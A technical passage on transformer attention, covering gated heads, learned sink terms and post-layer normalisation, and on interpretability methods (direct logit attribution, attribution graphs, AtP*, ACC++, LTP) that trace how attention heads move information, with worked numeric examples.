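| One gate per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Gate on each coordinate of v_j | 25 million | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| RMSNorm on each r_i | almost 0 | 5.847 | 60.15 |
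| Constant gate, the same for all inputs | almost 0 | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Gate after W_O, on the sum of all heads | 100 million | 6.017 | 59.41 |

The gate clearly helps, and more than adding the same number of parameters as extra heads. But nonlinearity between W_V and W_O explains only part of the improvement in the table. A gate with a single number per head still achieves 88% of the reduction in perplexity. That number could equally well multiply the write after W_O, so it changes only how strongly the head writes, not what it can do with a source. RMSNorm on each head's result likewise adds only a fixed gain and a variable scale. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from controlling the length of each head's write separately, which a gate on the sum of all heads can't do.

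The constant gate is even harder to reconcile with Qiu and colleagues' explanation. They attribute its gain to nonlinearity, but W_O could absorb a constant, so the head can compute exactly the same functions as it could without the gate. The improvement must come from how training proceeds or from chance.

Gating made training more stable. Doubling the learning rate raised a 48-layer model's perplexity from 7.421 to 9.195 without a gate, but only from 7.288 to 7.325 with one. The gate on r_i also gives a head another way to write nothing, so it relies less on an attention sink. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activations in the stream fell from about 1,053 to 94. When the gate was on the values instead, the largest activations fell to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of attention. Chen and colleagues also found that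 sinks can remain when massive activations shrink.

Motif 3 gates each coordinate just before W_O, and Kimi K3's latent-attention layers are also gated. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that Qiu and colleagues tested texts only up to 128,000 tokens, while the Kimi K3 report covers a million tokens but includes no measurements of sinks.

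### Learned sink terms

Another way to let a head write nothing is to add a learned number b to the softmax denominator:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + sum over k ≤ i of exp(s_ik))

Each head has its own b. The effect is the same as adding an imaginary source whose score is always b and whose value is zero. Both gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 use this design.

The weights on real tokens now sum to

T_i = E_i / (E_i + exp(b)), where E_i = sum over k ≤ i of exp(s_ik)

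As with an ordinary sink whose value is zero, the write is T_i times what the softmax over the other tokens would give. A sink term therefore acts like a gate with one number per head, but the attention scores determine that number. With b = 0, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give T_i = 0.917. Lowering all three scores by 5 reduces T_i to 0.070.

The head still has a fixed W_OV, and the derivative with respect to a score is still A_ij (u_j − h_i). The total-variation bound requires the u_j to include the imaginary source's zero vector. In gpt-oss, however, the value bias now contributes T_i W_O b_V, which varies with the text. The term q_i · b_K no longer cancels, because it raises or lowers the scores of all real tokens but leaves b unchanged, so a key bias can help switch the head on or off.

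### After the attention layer

In the designs so far, a layer simply adds up its heads' writes. Gemma 2 applies a second RMSNorm to this sum before adding it to the stream:

addition at position i = γ ⊙ (sum over heads of h_i) / ρ, where ρ is the root mean square of the sum

The gain can be folded into W_O, but the scale ρ depends on every head. If two heads write (3, 0) and (0, 4), the layer adds (0.849, 1.131) for a gain of 1. Without the second head it would add (1.414, 0), so removing that head increases the first head's contribution by two thirds. If ρ is held fixed, the heads' contributions are additive again. Normalising the sum also means that a layer can't add almost nothing by having all its heads write very short vectors, unless they are so short that the small constant normally added to ρ dominates.

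Some recent models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Motif 3, replace the single running sum with several parallel copies of the stream, called lanes here. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the lanes, adds its output to each lane with a different weight, and mixes the lanes using a matrix whose rows and columns each sum to one. This mixing preserves the total over all lanes, so the total is still a running sum in which each layer's output has a variable weight. However, later layers read other combinations of the lanes rather than this total.

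In Kimi K3, each layer computes its input by attention over earlier outputs. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that the layers form eight blocks and that each layer attends to at most nine vectors: block sums and the token's embedding. A head's write therefore reaches a later layer with a weight that depends on the text.

Softmax heads are also becoming a minority in some models. The other 69 attention layers of Kimi K3 use a form of linear attention, which has no softmax pattern to record. It keeps a fixed-size memory and corrects stored values much as Schlag and colleagues proposed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with the same three-to-one mixture of linear and softmax attention layers.

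The table shows the effect of each design on its own. In every row, the map from one source to one head's write has rank at most d_head.

| Design | Weights on real tokens sum to one | One fixed W_OV per head | Heads' writes add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before the head | yes, then divided by ρ_j | yes, including γ | yes |
| Value bias | yes | yes, plus a constant | yes |
| Rotary encoding | yes | yes, unless keys are also values | yes |
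| Grouped-query attention | yes | yes, with a shared W_V | yes |
| Latent attention | yes | yes, up to the latent's scale | yes |
| Merged entries (DeepSeek-V4) | yes, over blocks | no, varies with the source | yes |
| Gate on each coordinate | yes | no, varies with the destination | yes |
| One gate per head | no, after gating | yes | yes |
| Learned sink term | no | yes | yes |
| Normalisation after the layer | yes | yes, up to a common scale | only with the scale frozen |
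| Lanes or attention over layers | yes | yes | within a layer, then reweighted |

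## How attribution methods use the fixed pattern and add back the scores

Attribution methods divide a model's output among the parts that produced it. This is easiest when the parts add up, so many methods record the attention patterns on one input and then use only the linear part of each head. Other methods also try to explain the scores behind the patterns.

### Direct logit attribution

A head's write is one term in the final stream vector. Its direct effect on the logit of a token c is therefore the dot product of the write with w_c, the row of W_U for that token. The formula for the write splits this effect by source:

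w_cᵀ h_i = sum over j ≤ i of A_ij w_cᵀ W_OV x_j

This is direct logit attribution. In the toy head, position 3 attends to positions 1, 2 and 3 with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and these sources supply 2, −2 and 0 along the third coordinate. If the row for "road" is (0, 0, 4), the head adds 2 to the logit of "road". Position 1 contributes 4, position 2 contributes −2, and position 3 contributes nothing, although it has the same attention weight as position 2.

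The calculation takes one forward pass and is exact for the recorded input if the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed. Elhage and colleagues used it to study an induction head on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. For each token, they showed where the head attended and how much its write raised the logit of the next token, so readers could check whether copying from that position helped the prediction.

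Direct logit attribution leaves out a write's effects through later layers. For example, it misses how the previous-token head in an induction circuit helps the prediction by changing a later head's attention scores. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, give this omission as the reason the method reveals less about early layers. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that components at earlier positions have no direct effect on the final position's prediction. In their data on MLP units, at least half of all units had no direct effect, and the median ratio of direct to total effect among the rest was 0.77.

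### Chains of heads

Fixed patterns also make it possible to follow a vector through several heads. As an earlier section showed, two heads in successive layers form a virtual head with the pattern A₂A₁ and the matrix W_OV,₂ W_OV,₁. The weight that the virtual head gives source j at destination i is

(A₂A₁)_ij = sum over m of A₂,im A₁,mj

Suppose both heads attend mainly to the previous token. At position 5, the second head gives a weight of 0.9 to position 4 and 0.1 to position 5. At positions 4 and 5, the first head gives 0.8 to the previous position and 0.2 to the current one. The virtual head then gives 0.72 to position 3, 0.26 to position 4 and 0.02 to position 5, and these weights again sum to one.

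How much information gets through depends on the matrices. Written out, the product is

W_OV,₂ W_OV,₁ = W_O,₂ (W_V,₂ W_O,₁) W_V,₁

The matrix in brackets is only d_head × d_head. If it is zero, the second head's values contain nothing that the first head wrote, however strongly the second head attends to that position.

Elhage and colleagues measured such connections by dividing the size of W_OV,₂ W_OV,₁ by the product of the sizes of W_OV,₂ and W_OV,₁. A matrix's size here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They made similar comparisons for the second head's queries and keys, using W_QK, and subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In their two-layer model, the only significant connections ran from one first-layer head to the keys of some second-layer heads. They later fixed a software bug that had affected the diagram of these results.

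Many weak chains could still matter together. The repeated runs described earlier, which add back each head's saved output from the previous run, test for this. The number of runs grows with the model's depth rather than its number of paths, so an attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads needs at most 14 runs, even though it has 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths. Virtual heads mattered little in the two-layer model, so Elhage and colleagues concluded that its analysis should focus on individual second-layer heads.

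"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" suggests two reasons why larger models might use virtual heads more. The number of two-head chains grows with the square of the number of layers, and a full head may be wasteful for a task that moves little information, such as using earlier pronouns to tell whether a text is in the first or third person.

### Carrying features through W_OV

Direct logit attribution measures contributions to the logits, but the same calculation works for any direction that a later component reads. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used it to connect features in different layers. They first replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a wider network trained to approximate the MLP's output with few units active at a time. Each unit represents a feature. Its activation depends on the dot product of its encoder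 vector e with the stream, and the transcoder adds the unit's decoder vector d, multiplied by this activation, to the stream.

Suppose an earlier feature has activation z at source j. Through one head, it contributes the following amount to the input of a later feature at destination i, whose encoder vector is e′:

A_ij × z × (e′ᵀ W_OV d)

If the attention weight A_ij is 0.6, the activation z is 4 and the term in brackets is 0.5, the contribution is 1.2. The bracketed term depends only on trained weights, so an analyst can calculate it once and use it for every text. Only z and A_ij change with the text. To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues started from one feature, kept the largest contributions to it, and repeated the step for each of those contributors.

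The method requires transcoders that approximate the MLPs well and have understandable features. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, the researchers found clear patterns in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features. The comparison did not test how the method handles attention, since the method uses the recorded weight A_ij without explaining it.

Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed in 2025, apply the same approach to a whole prompt. The nodes include the active transcoder features, and each edge shows how much one feature influences another in a later layer. The graphs freeze attention patterns to keep these influences linear (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). An edge between two positions sums the contributions of all the heads and chains of heads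 that connect them.

### What the graphs left unexplained

An attribution graph of this kind shows what information moved but not why the heads attended to its source. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that this made the graphs useless for many prompts. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5 continued "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph's strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output showed that the model had copied the name, but not how it had found it.

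A multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended produced a similar graph. An edge connected the letter "B" in the list of options to the answer "B", but the graph didn't show why the model chose B over A or C. The edges also combined all the heads, so an analyst couldn't tell which heads to investigate.

Kamath and colleagues first separated the edges by head. Between features several layers apart, the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the stream at every layer and connected only adjacent layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head at a time. For a source feature with activation z_s and direction d_s, and a target feature with activation z_t and direction d_t, one head's share of the edge is

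z_s z_t A_ij (d_tᵀ W_OV d_s)

Kamath and colleagues call this share a head loading. Connecting the layers in this way makes influences through MLPs nonlinear, so an edge may describe only the prompt being analyzed.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Once the important heads are known, the next step is to explain their scores. The score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_head is linear in each stream vector separately. If both vectors are sums of features, multiplying out gives one term for every pair:

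s_ij = sum over a and b of z_a(i) z_b(j) (d_aᵀ W_QK d_b) / √d_head + terms with a bias or an error

Here z_a(i) is the activation of feature a at the destination, and z_b(j) is the activation of feature b at the source. The error terms contain what the autoencoder did not reproduce, so the full sum equals the score exactly. An analyst can sort the terms by size to see which combinations of features raised or lowered the score.

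A variant of the Aunt Sally prompt shows why pairs are necessary. Here the aunt is called Mary Sue, and the text breaks off after the second "Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue", and two kinds of pair raise the score between "Mary" at the end and the earlier "Sue". With invented numbers, the table of contributions might look like this:

| Feature at the destination | "Token after Mary" at the source | "Name of aunt or uncle" at the source |
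|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 4 | 0 |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" | 0 | 3 |

The score is 7. A single query-key channel couldn't produce this table, because in a rank-1 table with 4 and 3 on the diagonal, the entries for the mixed pairs must multiply to 12. Kamath and colleagues found no strong contributions from the mixed pairs, so the head must have used at least two channels. They also found several other interactions, including a general tendency to attend to names.

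A question about bananas shows what the scores add to an attribution graph. The model answered "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaced "yellow". Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties, and tracing back from "No" led to one for discordant statements. Both received strong input from features on the word "banana", and the slight differences in these inputs between the prompts did not explain the different answers.

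However, one group of heads, the "concordance heads", was responsible for the edge in the yellow case, and another group, the "discordance heads", was responsible for it in the red case. Pairs of banana and yellow features raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while pairs of banana and red features did the opposite. The scores, which the original graph omitted, therefore largely determined the choice between the two answers.

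Kamath and colleagues tested this by changing the features that supplied the heads' queries. In the yellow prompt, they weakened a yellow feature and strengthened a red one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped check the statement "18+5=23". The weights alone also pointed to these roles, since the eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads.

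This is good causal evidence for particular prompts, but the study doesn't give a success rate over a larger set of prompts. The method needs a trained autoencoder for every layer, and an analyst still has to interpret the pairs. Errors in the autoencoders can also hide part of the explanation. In the multiple-choice example, features for "correct answer" attracted attention, but the researchers couldn't fully trace how the model had computed those features.

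In another experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to remove a feature from the keys of roughly 3–10% of heads to stop the model copying "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suggest that other heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" when the altered heads stop doing so.

Splitting a score also isn't enough to explain the attention weight, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the other sources' scores too. Suppose one pair of features adds 5 to the scores of both available sources, and another adds 2 to the first source only, so the scores are 7 and 5. The larger contribution has no effect on the weights because it is the same for both sources, while the smaller one raises the first source's weight from 0.5 to 0.881. Kamath and colleagues can see the contributions at every position, but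 they have no automatic way to find the important comparisons.

### Recomputing the softmax in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues had already dealt with part of this problem in 2024. They wanted a faster alternative to activation patching, which replaces one component's activation on a prompt with its value from another prompt and reruns the rest of the model. This directly measures the component's total effect on the first prompt, but each component requires its own run. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion MLP units on a text of 1,024 tokens when the units at each position are counted separately.

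Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation:

estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − original activation) · gradient

The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. Its gradient includes the path through the attention scores, so the attention pattern isn't held fixed. But the gradient describes only small changes, so the method can miss the effect of a query or key on a head whose softmax is saturated.

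The improved version, AtP*, recalculates the softmax for each replaced query or key. If A′_ij are the new weights and g is the gradient of the output with respect to the head's write, a replaced query at destination i has the estimated effect

sum over j ≤ i of (A′_ij − A_ij) g · u_j

For a key, the method sums these terms over all destinations that can attend to it. It holds the values constant, as activation patching does when it replaces only a query or key. The remaining approximation is to treat everything after the head as linear.

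In the saturated toy head with weights 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, lowering the first score by ln 198 changes the write by −1.97, but the gradient estimate is only −0.16. AtP* recovers the full −1.97 because it calculates the new weights (1/3 each) and uses the gradient only to estimate how the change in weights affects the output.

Recomputing the weights separately for every replaced key would take a number of operations proportional to the cube of the text's length. Kramár and colleagues reduced this to the square of the length, and the corrections for all queries and keys together take less computation than two forward passes.

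Tests on Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters compared the estimates with true patching effects. In one test, the original prompt listed the city as Barcelona and the country as Spain, and the replacement listed Beijing and China. Attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys in Pythia-12B far too low, often when replacing them changed the attention weights considerably. Recomputing the softmax corrected most of these errors.

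The comparison supports using AtP* to find components that deserve a direct test. It provides little evidence about the accuracy of the estimated sizes, since Kramár and colleagues mainly evaluated how the components were ranked. They also used only a small set of prompts. The softmax correction applies only to the head whose query or key changes. If that head's write affects another saturated head in a later layer, the method still relies on the later head's gradient.

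AtP* also addresses errors that occur when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.1. To find such cases, the method repeats the backward pass, zeroing the gradient through a different layer's output each time, then averages the absolute values of the estimates. This takes about one backward pass per layer, or roughly half that if the passes share intermediate results.

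For attention components studied over many prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend using only the softmax correction, because averaging over prompts makes accidental cancellation less of a problem. To check for components that the method may have missed, they patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect among them.

### Integrating along the scores in ACC++

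AtP* can show that a query or key matters, but doesn't identify which information inside it caused the attention. Franco, Rohr and colleagues developed ACC++ to identify this information in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). For one attention weight, the method divides the stream vector into the outputs of earlier components, then divides each output along the singular directions of W_QK. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate cause. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, 144 earlier components and 64 directions give 9,216 candidates at the destination.

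Each candidate adds some amount c_j to the score of each source j. To calculate how much it contributes to the weight on one source s, ACC++ uses integrated gradients, which average the derivative along a path instead of taking it only at the end. The path starts with all scores at zero and raises them together to their actual values:

share of the weight = integral from t = 0 to 1 of A_is(t) × (c_s − sum over j ≤ i of A_ij(t) c_j) dt

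Here A_ij(t) is the attention weight when every score is t times its actual value. Subtracting the average c_j accounts for competition between sources. In the example with two sources, the contribution of 5 to both gets a share of zero, and the contribution of 2 to the first source gets 0.381, which equals the rise in that source's weight from 0.5 to 0.881.

Integrated gradients also help when several components cause saturation together. Suppose two earlier heads each supply half of the score advantage of ln 198 in the saturated toy head. Removing either contribution lowers the attention weight only from 0.99 to about 0.876, a fall of 0.114. Removing both lowers it to 0.333, a fall of 0.657. The two individual falls add up to only 0.228, whereas integrated gradients attribute half of the total fall, about 0.328, to each head.

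ACC++ then removes candidates in order of their shares, recalculating the softmax each time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. Franco and colleagues set this threshold at 1.5 to 2.5 times the weight that an even pattern would give. ACC++ doesn't recalculate the order during removal, so the final set may not be the smallest possible. It removes candidates from either the destination or the source at one time, keeping the other side constant.

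The method builds a graph for a prompt by starting with the components that directly affect the answer's logit and tracing the causes of the attention weights back through earlier heads. This takes one forward pass and requires no second prompt or autoencoder. The method accounts for biases and rotary encoding by transforming the stream vectors first, so they don't require a separate decomposition of W_QK.

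Its graphs are much smaller than those of an earlier version, ACC, which approximated the softmax with a linear function and chose components and directions separately. The table gives average sizes.

| Task and model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
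| Indirect object, Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Pronoun, Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |

A smaller graph is easier to read but could omit important causes. Franco and colleagues report that their graphs agreed with previously published circuits about as well as ACC's did. On the indirect-object task, removing or strengthening the selected signals also changed performance much more than doing the same to random signals. These interventions barely altered the stream vectors, whose cosine similarity to the originals stayed close to 0.99.

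A language model wrote a description of each signal from the texts where the signal was strongest. A signal counted as interpretable if its description fitted those texts better than random texts. This was true of 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Passing this test shows that a description contains some information about the signal, not that it is correct or complete.

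In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 helps complete both "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The signals showed that the head found the correct name differently in each prompt. A fixed-pattern analysis could easily miss this, because attending to the correct name and copying it could explain the head's write in both cases. In the second prompt, four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair", which helped head 9.9 find the name. In the first prompt, where the correct name comes first, the head relied on more general features of sentence structure.

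Each edge in an ACC++ graph explains an attention weight, so the graph doesn't trace where the information in the moved vectors came from. It also doesn't trace the causes of an MLP's output. In these respects it complements an attribution graph with frozen patterns, which traces the moved vectors but not the scores.

### Propagating through values, queries and keys

Jantsch and colleagues combine the value and score paths in one backward calculation called Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP). It starts with the unembedding vector of a chosen token as the target and propagates it back through each layer. A component's attribution score is the dot product of its output with the target that reaches it.

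For a target t at destination i, the value path sends the vector A_ij W_OVᵀ t to source j. The key path sends

A_ij ((u_j − h_i) · t) W_Kᵀ q_i / √d_head

which is the corresponding term of the full derivative, transposed. A similar term goes to the destination through the query. The method doesn't simply add the paths, though. The value path by itself already accounts for the whole write at the recorded attention weights, so adding the others at full strength would attribute more than the head wrote. LTP gives the value path half the total weight and the query and key paths a quarter each.

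The calculation needs one forward and one backward pass, and its running time doesn't grow with the number of components scored. Jantsch and colleagues report that it took 129 seconds on a set of long question-answering prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching. The method has to store the activations from the forward pass, which takes considerable memory for large models and long texts.

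The LTP scores were checked against the effects of all 1,024 heads, calculated by activation patching on 200 indirect-object prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation was 0.905 among heads with a real effect but only 0.39 over all heads, because about 900 had negligible effects and their order was mostly noise. LTP is therefore much better at finding the important heads on this task than at ordering all of them.

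A broader test removed or restored heads and MLP units in order of score. The combined score in the table is higher when removing the top components quickly destroys the prediction and restoring them quickly recovers it. It can exceed 100 because leaving out components that oppose an answer can make that answer more likely than in the original model.

| Ranking method | Factual recall | Indirect object |
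|---|---|---|
| Attention heads by activation size | 92.77 | 92.92 |
| Attribution patching | 81.39 | 84.39 |
| LTP | 123.50 | 86.87 |

LTP was clearly best on factual recall, but ranking heads by the size of their activations did better on indirect objects. Jantsch and colleagues attribute this partly to approximation errors and partly to using the logit as the target. A head that lowers the logits of competing answers makes the correct answer more probable, but its LTP score doesn't include this effect. The comparison leaves out AtP*, so we can't tell from it which treatment of the softmax works better.

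Treating the softmax as linear is still a weakness when heads are saturated. Their query and key terms are almost zero, as in attribution patching, and LTP then divides them by four. The scores of the input tokens also don't add up to the logit. On 200 factual prompts, the average normalised gap was 0.73, compared with 1.01 when Jantsch and colleagues multiplied each input by its gradient.

When the balance between paths was varied on the factual-recall prompts, scoring input tokens worked best with 50% to 70% of the weight on the paths that carry content. Scoring heads and MLP units worked best with about 20%, and performance fell sharply as the share rose further. This suggests that a fixed pattern is a poor basis for ranking components, even where it identifies the important words reasonably well. But the same setting also changed the balance between two parts of each MLP, one that carries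 content and one that controls how much of it passes, so attention scores may account for only some of the difference.
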